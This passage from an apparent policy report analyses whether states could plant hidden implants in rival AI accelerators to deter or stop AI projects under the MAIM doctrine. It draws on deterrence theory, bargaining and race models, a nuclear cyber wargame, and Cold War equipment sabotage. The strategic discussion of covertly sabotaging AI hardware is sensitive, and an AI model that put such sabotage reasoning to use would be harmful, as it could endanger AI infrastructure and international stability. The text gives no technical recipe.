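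Now suppose that another state announces that it has put implants in the government's accelerators, and that the government believes every word. It searches, and the search has a probability *s* of removing the whole threat. If the implants would certainly work otherwise, and the government has to commit to its project before it knows whether the search has succeeded, then

*p* = 1 − *s*.

The table gives the result for three searches of different quality.

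| Chance that the search succeeds (*s*) | Remaining chance of sabotage (*p*) | *V* = *c* | *V* = 100, *c* = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | Holds back | Holds back |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | Holds back | Goes ahead |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | Goes ahead | Goes ahead |

If the prize is only as large as the possible loss, announcing the sabotage still deters a rival whose search for it has a 40 per cent chance of working. The announcement no longer deters the rival if the prize is four times the loss and the search has a little over a 20 per cent chance of working. MAIM's proponents think the prize is world dominance, so the second case is probably closer to what they have in mind, and even that may understate the temptation.

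If the government could wait to learn for certain whether the search had worked, it would go ahead after a success and hold back after a failure. The announcement would then deter it with probability 1 − *s*, even if the prize were much larger than the loss. A real search would probably leave some doubt either way, because engineers who remove one kind of implant cannot be sure there isn't another.

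Complete belief is also a generous assumption. If the government gives the announcement only a probability *a* of being true, the remaining chance of sabotage is

*p* = *a*(1 − *s*).

Evidence that raises *a* tends to raise *s* as well. A bare claim might have an *a* of 0.2 and an *s* of only 0.1, since the engineers would hardly know where to start, which leaves *p* at 0.18. A full demonstration might raise *a* to 1 but also raise *s* to 0.6, which leaves *p* at 0.4. With equal stakes, neither would deter the rival. A state that could achieve an *a* of 0.8 and keep *s* down to 0.3 would just succeed, with *p* at 0.56. It is unclear whether any real disclosure about chips could do this, since it would have to convince the rival while giving its engineers little information.

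Libicki (2018) argues in *Expectations of Cyber Deterrence* that in the long run a threat of cyberattack is no greater than the cost of reducing the risk to a tolerable level, because a rational country would pay for protection against anything worse. This reasoning also limits the threat from an announced implant to the price of obtaining trustworthy chips, plus the harm caused by the delay. That price may be modest for a country with several suppliers, but enormous for one that has to buy its accelerators from companies in the country threatening it.

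### Which capabilities a state can afford to reveal

In 2016, Robert Work, then the American deputy secretary of defense, said of the Pentagon's policy, "We will reveal for deterrence, and we will conceal for war-fighting advantage." That policy does not specify which capabilities to reveal. Green and Long suggest considering whether the state has other ways of doing the same job and how well the adversary could respond. A state that can replace a capability loses less by exposing it. If the adversary would respond slowly or badly, the capability may stay useful long after it is revealed.

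| | Adversary can respond quickly | Adversary can respond only slowly |
|---|---|---|
| **Capability is unique** | Conceal | Depends on the case |
| **State has substitutes** | Depends on the case | Reveal |

Their longer, peer-reviewed paper, *Conceal or Reveal?* (2020), tests the argument on Cold War anti-submarine warfare. The United States hid its ability to track Soviet submarines in the 1960s but was much more open about it in the 1980s.

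Green and Long advise states to conceal capabilities that are unique, which weakens the case for revealing chip implants. A state that could also stop a project by hacking it, bribing its staff or bombing its power supply could risk losing its implants by revealing them. But it could base its threat on those other means and would gain little by mentioning the chips. The implants would matter most against a project that was protected from everything else, and in that case they would be unique.

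A state might be able to avoid this trade-off if it can replace its implants. One of Mahnken's criteria for revealing a capability is how quickly and easily the state can take the next step in the competition. A country whose companies make most of the world's accelerators might hope to alter the next generation before owners had finished checking the last. Its customers would presumably expect this. They might still buy the next generation if nobody else made anything comparable, but they would test it much more carefully.

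Implants do better on the second test. Long told International Security that the target of a cyber capability may need to correct only a few lines of code and send out an update, whereas fixing something physical can take years. Accelerators are physical, and an owner cannot replace 100,000 of them in a week and may have no other supplier that could make as many. So although a software flaw might be fixed within a day of being announced, an implant could keep some of its value for months.

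Even so, the owner could avoid replacing every chip by testing a sample, moving suspect accelerators to work where a failure would do little harm, and keeping the ones it trusted for its main AI project. That would reduce its computing power, perhaps severely, but it would be much quicker than buying a new data centre. How fast an adversary responds also depends on its institutions. Green and Long suggest that in 1983 Washington could risk exposing its interception of Soviet air-defence radio partly because the Soviet Air Defence Forces were likely to resist changing their procedures. An AI company with billions of dollars at stake would probably react faster.

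On balance, implants seem to belong in the table's top right-hand cell, for capabilities that are hard to replace but slow to counter. Long says the decision in such cases depends on an estimate of how long the adversary would take to fix the problem. A foreign saboteur would find this hard to estimate, because it depends on the rival's stock of other chips and on tests that the rival might keep secret.

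A rival that found foreign implants in its accelerators would also have a strong reason to make its own chips. This might benefit the saboteur for some years if the rival paid for it with money from its AI research, and Mahnken recommends revealing some weapons specifically to provoke expensive responses. But if the new industry succeeded, the saboteur would permanently lose its access to the rival's chips.

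Allison, Herzog and colleagues (2020) warn in *Correspondence*, an exchange with Green and Long, that revealing capabilities will also help the technology spread. A rival with implants in its chips would already own thousands of specimens and, once it knew about them, could study them for ideas to use against the state that made them. Other governments and criminal groups could also learn from the chips if they got hold of them.

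### Showing the effect but not the mechanism

The best way around the trade-off may be to show what a capability can do while hiding how it works. Green and Long think the United States did this with stealth aircraft in the 1980s, by letting the Soviet Union learn that the aircraft worked while misleading it about how. They caution that such deception may avoid the trade-off only temporarily. In a simpler example from Holmes, a navy could convince foreign governments that it can hit ships from a certain distance without releasing its missile's technical data.

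Implants are a harder case because the navy keeps its missile, while the saboteur's implants are in the rival's building, where the rival's engineers can take them apart. Learning that a missile exists also does little to help a ship avoid it, but a rival who learns that the problem is in its accelerators can stop checking its software, staff and power supply and put all its effort into examining the accelerators.

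A state could try to demonstrate the capability without revealing that it involves chips. It might tell a rival privately that a training run would fail on a certain day, make it fail, and give no explanation. The rival would then have good evidence that somebody could stop its project, but would have several possible causes to investigate. In the notation used above, *a* would be high and *s* would be lower than after an open admission. But the rival would still have the failed machines, and its engineers might trace the fault to the chips within a few weeks. How long this approach delayed discovery would depend on the quality of the investigation.

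Neuman and Poznansky (2016), in *Swaggering in Cyberspace*, propose revealing one secret vulnerability as evidence of others. A government sends its opponent's leaders a private message that states what it wants and points out a flaw in their systems that they hadn't known about. The opponent can fix that flaw, but it now has reason to think that the government knows of more, that it cares enough about the dispute to give up something valuable, and, if the flaw was dangerous, that the stakes are high. Because the message is private, the leaders can give way without embarrassment.

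A saboteur could adapt this by exposing implants in an old model of accelerator that data centres were about to retire. Mahnken uses the word "divestitures" for demonstrations that get the last value out of a fading capability. The rival would have to wonder whether newer chips also contained implants. However, Neuman and Poznansky's method is convincing partly because the state gives up something valuable, and implants in nearly obsolete chips are worth very little. A state that had altered only one generation of chips might do the same and hope the rival would assume that others were altered too.

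Neuman and Poznansky also warn that revealing one cyber weapon may expose others, since several can rely on the same way in. They hope that highly tailored weapons will reduce this risk. Implants might share even more, because the state may have used the same companies and methods for successive generations of chips. Investigators would then learn from the old chip what to look for in the new one. The target might also misread the threat as helpful advice about its old accelerators and simply upgrade them.

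Finally, Neuman and Poznansky think that cyber threats are too weak to win very large concessions. They note that the United States would not give up Hawaii to avoid a blackout. A rival might well see giving up a bid for superintelligence as closer to giving up Hawaii than to a minor concession. But the comparison understates the threat from implants a little, because the United States would still have Hawaii after a blackout, while working implants would take away the project itself. The rival would therefore be giving up something it expected to lose anyway.

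### Revealing a capability during a crisis

The value of revealing a secret capability also depends on timing. In *Competition in the Shadow of Technology*, written for the Washington think tank CSIS, Jensen and colleagues (2024) built a formal model of a crisis in which two states bargain without knowing each other's true military strength. Each state can reveal a secret weapon to correct the other's estimate. They conclude that revealing a weapon is rational in three situations.

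A state may reveal a weapon instead of applying open military pressure. This works only if the state is much stronger than its opponent believes, and the opponent notices the weapon and revises its estimates. When the two sides are about equal, a state may reveal a weapon to restrain an opponent that is taking large risks, perhaps because the opponent's leaders feel they are losing. A state may also reveal one to compensate for a poor performance elsewhere, such as a war that has made its forces look weak.

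Each of these could arise in a dispute over AI. A government might announce implants instead of bombing a data centre, or because a rival had fallen behind and was gambling on a recursion, or after a failed cyberattack had made its other threats look empty. But the rival has to believe that the revealed weapon will still work in the coming fight. It may not believe this of an implant, and Jensen and colleagues themselves warn that revealing a new capability can give an adversary time to develop countermeasures.

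Long is more sceptical about revealing a capability in a crisis. He told International Security that this is of limited use unless the state can lock in what it gains. Otherwise the opponent backs down, fixes the weaknesses it has just learned about, and returns to the dispute in, say, two years. He thinks revealing one is more useful in long peacetime competition, where it can influence which forces an opponent builds.

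His objection may be weaker for AI than for the territorial disputes he has in mind. Two years would be a long time in a race to superintelligence, and states might use it to negotiate limits and inspections, which is how MAIM's supporters hope to use any delay. Chips are also slow to replace, so a government that learned of the implants a month before it planned to start a recursion could not buy new ones in time.

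But a month is also a short time to convince the rival that the implants exist. A state that had failed to stop its rival by other means would have good reason to falsely claim, at the last minute, to have planted implants. The rival's leaders would know this and would probably want proof. If the state disabled some of the accelerators as proof, the rival would have to decide whether the rest were safe to use before it had time to search them properly. This is perhaps the most favourable case for revealing an implant, although the threat has by then failed to prevent the preparations and is being used to interrupt them.

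### General and specific threats

A state can threaten a rival's project without mentioning chips. A general threat ("we can stop your project") reveals much less to the rival's engineers than a specific one ("your chips are compromised").

Libicki thinks that general threats are normal. He argues that an American president need not threaten to take down a particular power grid, provided that other countries understand that certain behaviour will anger the United States and that it has many ways to respond. He cites Barack Obama's remark in 2015 that, in cyberspace, "we're still the best at this". In his testimony to Congress, *It Takes More than Offensive Capability to Have an Effective Cyberdeterrence Posture* (2017), Libicki says that other countries credit the United States with Stuxnet, and that America's real abilities matter less for deterrence as long as those countries "believe we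 can do magic".

MAIM is closer to a general threat. Hendrycks and colleagues want rivals to know that states are ready to sabotage a dangerous AI project, and they describe many ways of doing it. A state could largely convey that readiness without revealing which method it prefers, so a general threat avoids the worst of the trade-off.

A general threat, which doesn't say what would be sabotaged, avoids only part of this trade-off. A government that takes it seriously will review everything its project depends on, including the chips. It would have to divide its effort among networks, staff, power, cooling and hardware, so it would be less likely to find an implant than if it had been told where to look. But a very determined government might check everything thoroughly, and a threat frightening enough to make the rival stop would probably also make it check.

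A specific threat can also make a rival doubt that other measures would follow. Libicki points out that if the United States keeps emphasising cyberattack, an aggressor may conclude that it has become less willing to use harsher weapons. He is writing about punishment, but the same could happen with threats to disable a project. A rival warned only about compromised chips may decide that it will be safe once it has replaced them. A more general threat that the project will fail one way or another leaves the rival with no single problem to fix.

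People can also easily talk themselves out of believing a general threat. Libicki argues that leaders tempted by aggression tend to be optimists, and will assume that a weapon with uncertain effects won't work or won't do much damage. If two threats have the same expected effect, he thinks the more predictable one will deter better. A government eager to build superintelligence might well assume that its opponents' unnamed methods would fail. This is the best argument for making a specific threat, but doing so brings back the danger that the rival will search for the sabotage.

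When the state makes only a general threat, its hidden implants add nothing to deterrence if the rival would make the same decision were the implants absent and everything the rival can observe unchanged.

Suppose a rival will hold back only if it thinks the chance of sabotage is above 50 per cent. It knows about the state's hackers and spies, and correctly estimates that they would stop its project 40 per cent of the time. It does not know that its accelerators also contain implants, which would work in half of the cases where the hackers and spies failed. The true chance of sabotage is therefore 70 per cent, but the rival believes it is 40 per cent, so it goes ahead and will probably fail. The secret implants make the state much better able to carry out its threat, but do not help it deter the rival. If the rival had wrongly put the hackers and spies' chance of success at 60 per cent, it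 would have held back with or without the implants.

Implants could still help indirectly. A government that is confident it can stop a project may draw firmer red lines and hold to them under pressure, and its rival may notice this. The effect would be unreliable, since a good bluffer can also act confidently and the officials talking to the rival might not know about the implants. But the rival might know the government's leaders well enough to tell that they were unusually confident.

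Using the implants could also strengthen later threats. Stuxnet still adds to America's reputation for cyberattack, long after it stopped working against Iran. An attack has this effect only if other governments find out about it and have some idea who was responsible. Libicki notes that secret reprisals do little to persuade other countries. So a state that wanted a reputation for stopping AI projects would have to let the world learn of at least one success, and would probably lose the implants it used.

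The implants would be of most direct use if the rival ignored a general threat. A state with working implants could then stop the project without sending missiles, whereas a state without them would have to back down or try something more violent. This is a good reason to want implants for carrying out the threat, but not for deterrence, since the rival would learn of them only after deciding to go ahead.

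## Hidden sabotage and the risk of war: models and wargames

A government that can secretly stop a rival's AI project has an alternative to bombing it. Whether this makes war less likely depends partly on how the secrecy affects crisis stability, the degree to which neither side in a crisis gains by striking first. Two governments tend to bargain badly when they disagree about which of them is stronger, and a hidden capability makes them disagree. The closest research is about hacking nuclear weapons, so its lessons need some adapting to apply to AI chips.

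### How a hidden advantage spoils bargaining

*Thermonuclear Cyberwar* (Gartzke and Lindsay, 2016) examines what happens when one nuclear power has secretly hacked another's nuclear command and control system. Leaders use this network of sensors, headquarters and communication links to detect an attack and order a launch.

Gartzke and Lindsay start from the theory that wars happen when the two sides expect different results from fighting. If both agreed on who would win and at what cost, they could usually find a settlement that each preferred to war. Nuclear weapons help them agree, because a state can show off its missiles without making them much less deadly. The Soviet Union paraded its missiles through Red Square and let satellites photograph its bases. A hacker can't be so open, because the victim would repair the flaw. Gartzke and Lindsay compare this to Japan's position in 1941, when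 it could not use its planned attack on Pearl Harbor as a threat because the United States would have dispersed its fleet.

Secrecy can prevent a deal, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose two states dispute something worth 100, and each would lose 10 by fighting, whoever wins. If both think the odds are even, each expects 40 from fighting, so both will accept any deal that gives the first state between 40 and 60. If the first state then secretly gains a capability that raises its chance of winning to 80 per cent, it will insist on at least 70, but the second state will still think the odds are even and offer no more than 60.

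More generally, let *q*₁ and *q*₂ be the two sides' estimates of the first state's chance of winning, *k*₁ and *k*₂ their costs of fighting, and *W* the value of what they dispute. A deal is possible only if

*q*₁ − *q*₂ ≤ (*k*₁ + *k*₂) / *W*.

The first state could close the gap by explaining why it is so confident, but the second would then fix the flaw, and the odds would be even again.

Nuclear war is so costly that the right-hand side is normally very large, which is why nuclear powers have usually found a way to avoid it. An attack on command and control is unusual because it also reduces the attacker's expected cost of war. *A Game Theoretic Model of Thermonuclear Cyberwar*, from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, models this kind of situation as a game of chicken in which each side can stand firm or back down, and one or both may have a secret cyber capability.

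Suppose that a state gains 10 by standing firm against a rival that backs down, loses 10 by backing down alone, and loses 100 in a clash, as does its rival. If both back down, neither gains or loses. A state should stand firm only if it thinks there is less than a 10 per cent chance that its rival will too. But if a hidden capability cuts one state's loss from a clash to 5, that state does better by standing firm whatever its rival does. The rival, assuming that both still fear a clash equally, may also stand firm, hoping the other will back down.

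Gartzke and Lindsay think that allies could make this worse. A country that relies on a protector's nuclear weapons might provoke its neighbours without realising that somebody has disabled those weapons.

### What changes if the target finds out

The risk of war depends on what the target knows. Gartzke and Lindsay sort the outcomes of a nuclear crisis by whether the attacker has actually penetrated the target's systems, whether the target detects anything, and whether it can fix the problem.

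| | No real intrusion | Real intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| **Target detects nothing** | Deterrence | War |
| **Target detects a problem but cannot fix it** | Bluff, or use it or lose it | Coercion, or use it or lose it |
| **Target detects a problem and fixes it** | Spiral of hostility | Spiral of hostility |

"War" here means only a greater risk of war. "Use it or lose it" means that a target that fears losing its weapons may fire them while it still can. The left-hand column allows for false alarms, which an attacker might cause deliberately. Fixing the problem restores the military balance, but the target has learned something about its rival's intentions.

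Gartzke and Lindsay assume that most cyber capabilities stop working once the target discovers them, but they mention implants in hard-to-reach hardware as a possible exception. The attacker could reveal these implants to win concessions if the target could not remove them in time. This supports the earlier argument that a crisis may be the best time to disclose an implant.

Like Long, they doubt that concessions won this way would last, and they advise an attacker to back up its brief advantage with other threats, such as forces on visible alert. In a dispute over AI, following this advice would make quiet sabotage much less appealing, since the saboteur would also be mobilising its armed forces.

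An alleged American programme called CANOPY WING shows another problem with capabilities that work only once. According to documents that an East German intelligence officer obtained, it would have disrupted Soviet command and communications. Gartzke and Lindsay doubt that anyone planned to do this without also attacking. The Soviet Union would have recovered, expected an attack and repaired the weaknesses, so the United States would have had a strong reason to launch a massive strike at the same time. A state with implants may also be able to use them only once, but whether it would want to follow up with missiles depends on what the implants had disabled.

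### Testing the theory with 580 players

Gartzke and Lindsay's argument is theoretical. Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, used a wargame to test how people behave with such capabilities. Between 2018 and 2020, 580 players in 115 teams took part in locations including the US Naval War College, Stanford University, Norway and Argentina, as well as online.

Each team of four to six people acted as the cabinet of a fictional country in a crisis with an equally strong nuclear-armed neighbour. In the first scenario, the neighbour stirs up an uprising in a border region and declares the region its own. In the second, it has invaded and is considering using nuclear weapons first. Teams wrote a plan for each scenario, choosing from 16 possible actions. Players then answered a survey about their reasons.

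The researchers randomly divided the teams into four groups. Teams in the first group had an exploit, a way of using a flaw in the neighbour's command system that would probably stop the neighbour from launching nuclear weapons. Teams in the second learned that the neighbour had such an exploit against them. Teams in the third had both the exploit and the vulnerability, and a control group had neither. The descriptions of the exploit and the vulnerability were nearly identical, and both left it unclear how long the effect would last.

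| What the team had | Nuclear alert in the first scenario | Nuclear attack in the second scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 41% | 21% |
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% | 11% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | 0% |

No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario. The percentages for the second imply that about eight of the 97 teams did, all of them among the 50 with an exploit. If the exploit made no difference, the chance that all the nuclear attacks would come from that group would be under half a per cent. But with so few nuclear attacks, the gap between the top two rows may be due to chance.

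The exploit seems to have made teams bolder in other ways too. In the second scenario, 43 teams described plans to attack the neighbour's nuclear forces, and all but four of these plans included a cyberattack on its command system. Nineteen combined the cyberattack with other means, such as air strikes. Players also trusted the exploit more than its description justified. Some teams with a vulnerability planned to repair it, although the researchers had said the teams didn't know how. Just over 30 per cent of teams without an exploit included one in their plans anyway.

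Knowing about a vulnerability mostly made players cautious. Among players whose team had only the vulnerability, 60 per cent in the first scenario and 48 per cent in the second said it had restrained their use of nuclear weapons, which is more restraint than the "use it or lose it" argument would suggest. But some teams gave junior commanders authority to launch or planned to automate the decision, which could lead to an accidental war. One team ordered its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons even if the neighbour attacked only its command system.

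Mutual vulnerability did little to restrain the use of exploits in a severe crisis. In the first scenario, 45 per cent of teams with only an exploit used it, compared with about half that share of teams with both an exploit and a vulnerability. In the second, the figures were 82 and 92 per cent. If the United States and China each had hidden access to the other's AI hardware, neither could safely assume that fear of retaliation in kind would restrain the other.

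The game supports only half of Gartzke and Lindsay's theory. It shows that people with a secret advantage become bolder, but not what happens when they face a rival who knows nothing about it, because the vulnerable teams knew they were vulnerable and no team faced a live opponent. Schneider and colleagues also deliberately made the exploit unrealistically powerful to test whether cyber capabilities would matter even in an extreme case. About 71 per cent of the players were American, and only about one in six had nuclear expertise.

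### How far AI chips resemble nuclear command

Schneider and colleagues count hardware back doors among the vulnerabilities an exploit can use. Like the exploit in their game, an implant in an AI chip would be secret and perhaps deniable, and its owner would not know how long it would keep working. Ministers told that it had "a high probability of success" might trust it as readily as the players trusted the exploit.

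The main difference is that chip implants disable AI accelerators rather than a nuclear command system. A country that loses its nuclear command system may be unable to answer a nuclear attack, which tempts its enemy to strike and its own leaders to delegate the decision to launch. If it loses only its AI accelerators, it still has its nuclear weapons, so it has no need to fire them before they become useless, and the saboteur has not gained a chance to win a nuclear war. The game's most alarming results therefore probably overstate the danger from chip implants.

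The difference would be smaller if the implants only disabled the chips for a few weeks, because the saboteur might then be tempted to bomb the data centre before it recovered. Permanent damage would remove that temptation but give the owner a larger loss to avenge.

Sabotage would also be harder to distinguish from the start of a war if the affected chips did military work. Acton (2020), in *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation*, defines inadvertent escalation as escalation that results from operations or threats not intended to be escalatory. Schneider (2026), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, argues that this becomes more likely when nuclear and conventional networks overlap, and that the most dangerous cyberattacks are those that make leaders distrust their data. If an army used the same model of accelerator as an AI laboratory, it might mistake a wave of failures for the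 start of a war. Implants that quietly corrupted results might be worse than ones that stopped the chips, because commanders could not tell which of their systems still worked.

In the bargaining problem described earlier, a saboteur who expects to stay anonymous loses little by using hidden implants, so *k*₁ is close to zero. Even a modest difference between the two sides' estimates can then rule out a deal. Implants could therefore make sabotage more likely while making a deliberate first strike less likely. Whether the sabotage led to war would depend mostly on how the victim responded.

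### Tabletop exercises about AI

MIRI describes exercises in which covert sabotage slowed both countries' AI projects but stopped neither. These exercises are closer to this report's subject than a nuclear wargame is. MIRI calls the result "a stable dynamic". If that is right, covert sabotage may be less likely to start a war than Gartzke and Lindsay's theory suggests. But this kind of stability would disappoint supporters of MAIM, who want both sides to stop racing.

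The evidence is one author's impression, with no count of how many games were played to the end or ended in war. In exercises like these, a facilitator usually decides how much damage an attack does, so the outcome may reflect the facilitator's assumptions more than the effects of sabotage. Other games have gone worse. Gartzke and Lindsay mention an Israeli exercise about a regional conflict in which cyberattacks nearly led to a clash between the United States and Russia.

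### Models of the race

Several formal models address why states would race. The simplest is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, although both would gain from mutual restraint. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the United States and China this way. In its model, cooperation would produce the most economic growth, but in equilibrium each country sabotages the other.

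Root then adds "wonder weapons" that a breakthrough might provide, repeated play, and the option of a preemptive strike. Each makes the competition worse. This is surprising for repeated play, since players who expect to meet again can often sustain cooperation by punishing cheats. The prospects for cooperation improve only after Root adds shared dangers that build up over time, such as misuse or loss of control.

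Abraham, Kavner and Moon's model for RAND also gives some hope. As Tan (2026) describes it in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, restraint becomes stable when the expected harm from an uncontrolled AI exceeds the advantage of being first. Tan argues that this stops being true once the race is under way. Tan uses "preemption" to mean deploying artificial general intelligence before a rival does, not attacking the rival.

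A simplified version of Tan's argument needs only four quantities. The first state to deploy wins a prize *P* and pays a cost *I*. There is a probability *r* of a catastrophe, which costs every state *D*, and the second state gets no prize. The expected payoffs are

first state: (1 − *r*)*P* − *rD* − *I*

second state: −*rD*.

Being first is better whenever (1 − *r*)*P* is greater than *I*. The size of the catastrophe doesn't affect this comparison, because both states suffer it whichever one causes it. With a prize (*P*) of 100, a cost (*I*) of 10, a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe (*r*) and a loss of 1,000, the first state expects −130 and the second −200. Both would be better off if neither deployed, but each would rather be first than second. Tan calls the conditions in which this happens the "suicide region". If the catastrophe were ten times worse, being first would still be better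 by 70.

The argument depends on each state believing that its rival will deploy if it doesn't. Sabotage, which Tan's model leaves out, could change that. Suppose that one state in the example above can wait and try to stop its rival with hidden implants. If the implants work, nobody deploys and the state loses nothing. If they fail, it loses 200. Ignoring the cost of the sabotage, waiting is better than deploying first if the implants have more than a 35 per cent chance of working. If the loss from the catastrophe would be 10,000, a chance of only 3.5 per cent is enough.

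The best argument that hidden implants could help keep the peace may be that they could reassure the state that planted them, which would then have less reason to rush. The implants cannot deter a rival who doesn't know about them, but this restraint doesn't require the rival to know, because it depends only on the state's own beliefs.

The argument has two weaknesses. Schneider's players overestimated their exploits, and a government that did the same might wait calmly while its rival finished. The argument also works only for a government that seriously fears a catastrophe. Without a risk of catastrophe, the same state would expect a payoff of 90 from deploying first and could use its implants to make sure it won.

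Tan's own remedies are to hold developers liable for unsafe deployment and to share the prize. If the winner took 55 of the 100 and the loser 45, being first would bring an extra 10 before costs. A 20 per cent risk of catastrophe would reduce that expected gain to 8, which is less than the cost of deploying. Hendrycks's proposal to share the benefits of superintelligence would work similarly, if rivals believed the winner would keep its promise.

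### When a government might attack first

A preventive attack aims to stop a rival from becoming more powerful later, whereas a preemptive attack responds to one that seems imminent. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash examine two reasons artificial general intelligence might tempt states into preventive war. A state might want to secure the technology's advantages for itself or deny them to its rival.

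The newsletter Import AI sums up their answer to whether the race makes war more likely as "Yes, if people believe in powerful AI". It points out that officials need to know what the technology could do, but the more convincingly advisers warn them, the more tempted they may be to attack. Supporters of MAIM face the same difficulty, since their theory depends on officials being alarmed.

RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* suggests that uncertainty about what artificial general intelligence will do may make preventive action more tempting, but may also discourage leaders from taking great risks over a danger whose size and timing are unclear.

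CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, divides the race into four phases: both states are pursuing artificial general intelligence, one is about to reach it, one has it alone, and both have it. An implant would probably matter most in the second phase, when the state that is behind has the strongest reason to act and little time left. But CNAS warns that the phases could blur together, in which case nobody would know when the second had begun.

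Mazarr sees few signs that leaders think this way yet. He says American officials assume their country is ahead and can stay ahead, while most Chinese experts expect a gradual contest in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. The Chinese security minister's warning about American AI suggests that leaders may not stay this calm.

Implants might give a leader who does feel threatened a reason to wait for clearer evidence, when an early air strike could otherwise seem safer than letting the project continue. The leader might not wait, however, if the fear of losing the implants became a reason to use them early.

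### When covert sabotage stops working

If better security defeats covert sabotage, a state that still wants to stop a rival may have only open attack left. Implants could delay that point, but they could also make it arrive more suddenly. A state usually finds out quickly when its hackers lose access to a network, but it may not learn that its implants have been found until it tries to use them. Suppose a rival's automated research will take twelve weeks to produce a superintelligence, and the state waits until the tenth week to trigger its implants. If they fail, it has two weeks to negotiate, prepare another cyberattack or launch missiles, and only the missiles are likely to be ready.

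A government could avoid this by preparing other methods and by acting early enough that it could still negotiate if the attempt failed. Both would reduce the benefit of having implants, because the government would have to pay for alternatives it hoped not to need and give up some of the extra time the implants gave it to check whether the project was really dangerous.

### Keeping projects vulnerable or making them resilient

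Supporters of MAIM and their critics at RAND draw opposite conclusions from the risk of war. Hendrycks and colleagues want AI projects to stay vulnerable, so that no state dares to bid for dominance. IAPS separates this recommendation from the prediction that states will sabotage each other anyway. A strategist could accept the prediction and still think governments should protect their data centres. The recommendation adds the claim that the safest likely path is for the United States and China to advance slowly together, each under threat of sabotage by the other.

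Mazarr thinks this gets the lesson of the Cold War backwards. He and his colleagues say MAIM would probably lead to a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Nuclear deterrence was stable because neither side could destroy the other's ability to retaliate, so neither gained by attacking first. Under MAIM, both sides would always be ready to attack, and neither would be sure when the other had crossed the line. He adds that a state which reached superintelligence before its rival struck could probably block the attack, which gives the rival a reason to strike early and the developer a reason to hurry.

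In his alternative, "Resilient Equilibrium", the United States and China would first formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress. Each side would also watch the other's work closely and invest enough to avoid falling far behind. The most important part is resilience, which includes hiding, dispersing and defending AI infrastructure and keeping spare capacity. An attacker would then expect the project to survive and its owner to retaliate.

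Frelinger and Mueller's Rideout strategy also borrows from the Cold War. It would protect the AI industry and prepare the United States to counter new weapons that a rival's AI made possible. The strategy aims to avoid disaster however the AI race turns out, rather than to win the race or slow it.

But resilience protects reckless projects as well as careful ones. If a laboratory were about to lose control of a superintelligence, other states might badly want it to be easy to sabotage. Because Mazarr expects gradual progress, he doubts that any single project will suddenly become that dangerous, though he concedes that one clear threshold could change this. The choice between the two strategies therefore depends largely on how fast AI will advance near the end. Faster progress strengthens the case for being able to stop a project, but it also makes it more dangerous for both sides to be waiting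 for a reason to stop one.

Hidden implants fit neither strategy well. MAIM needs a vulnerability that the rival knows about, and implants would undermine the promises on which Mazarr wants to build trust. A state that promised not to attack its rival's AI projects might already have implants in the rival's chips. If it said nothing and the rival found them, the promise would look like a trick. If it disclosed them, the rival would have to take its word that there were no others.

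## Past sabotage hidden in equipment

Since the 1980s, several states have hidden sabotage in equipment that their rivals later used. The best-known cases involve stolen Soviet technology, Iranian centrifuges and Hezbollah's pagers. None involves AI chips, but they show how long hidden sabotage can last, what it achieves, and whether anyone tried to use it as a threat beforehand. The evidence is stronger for some cases than for others. An Israeli prime minister has openly admitted to the pager attack, while the most famous Cold War story depends largely on one memoir.

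### The Farewell dossier

In 1981, Colonel Vladimir Vetrov of the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, became a source for French intelligence, code-named Farewell. He worked in the directorate that stole Western technology. He supplied about 4,000 documents, including a list of what the KGB still wanted, and France shared them with the United States.

In *The Farewell Dossier*, an essay for a CIA journal, Gus Weiss recalls a proposal he made to the agency's director, William Casey, in January 1982. He suggested that the United States supply the items on the Soviet list in versions that looked genuine on arrival but failed later. Casey liked the idea, and American companies helped prepare the goods. Weiss says that altered chips ended up in Soviet military equipment, flawed turbines on a gas pipeline, and defective plans in chemical plants and a tractor factory. Green and Long note that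 the same dossier may have helped the Pentagon mislead Moscow about stealth aircraft.

Weiss says the Soviet Union never detected the programme, but he designed it and gives no figures for the damage. Casey ended the KGB's collection in Europe through a separate decision to warn NATO governments about it. About 200 Soviet intelligence officers and their sources were then expelled or exposed, which must also have removed many of the people collecting the altered goods.

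Nobody threatened the Soviet Union with this sabotage, but Weiss considered what would happen if Moscow learned of it. He expected the Soviets, "being a suspicious lot", to reject everything their spies had collected, so that the operation "would succeed even if compromised". Similarly, a government that found implants in some of its accelerators might stop trusting all of them, and so lose computing power even if nobody triggered the implants.

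Distrust of equipment works best against a country with no good alternative. Weiss puts the Soviet Union more than a decade behind in microelectronics, so rejecting Western designs would have hurt it badly. But distrust slows all of a rival's AI projects alike, so, like a bluff, it gives the rival little reason to avoid a recursion.

### The Siberian pipeline explosion

In 2004, The Moscow Times' *CIA Sabotage 'Helped Crush Soviet Economy'* reported a more dramatic version of the story. Thomas Reed, a former air force secretary who had served on the National Security Council with Weiss, claimed that altered software had blown up a Siberian gas pipeline in 1982. In his memoir, *At the Abyss*, Reed described the result as the "most monumental non-nuclear explosion and fire ever seen from space".

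Little evidence supports this. The National Security Archive, which collects declassified documents, retold the story in *Agent Farewell and the Siberian Pipeline Explosion* (2013) but acknowledged that it had found no government records of the explosion and was relying largely on Reed. Weiss's own essay mentions faulty turbines on a pipeline but no sabotaged software or explosion.

The three accounts may not be independent either, since all of them could come from Weiss. Nextgov's *Tech sabotage during the Cold War* (2004) reprints a passage in which Reed calls Weiss one of his associates. William Safire, whose column in the Taipei Times (2004) also credits Weiss with the explosion, had worked down the hall from Weiss in the Nixon administration.

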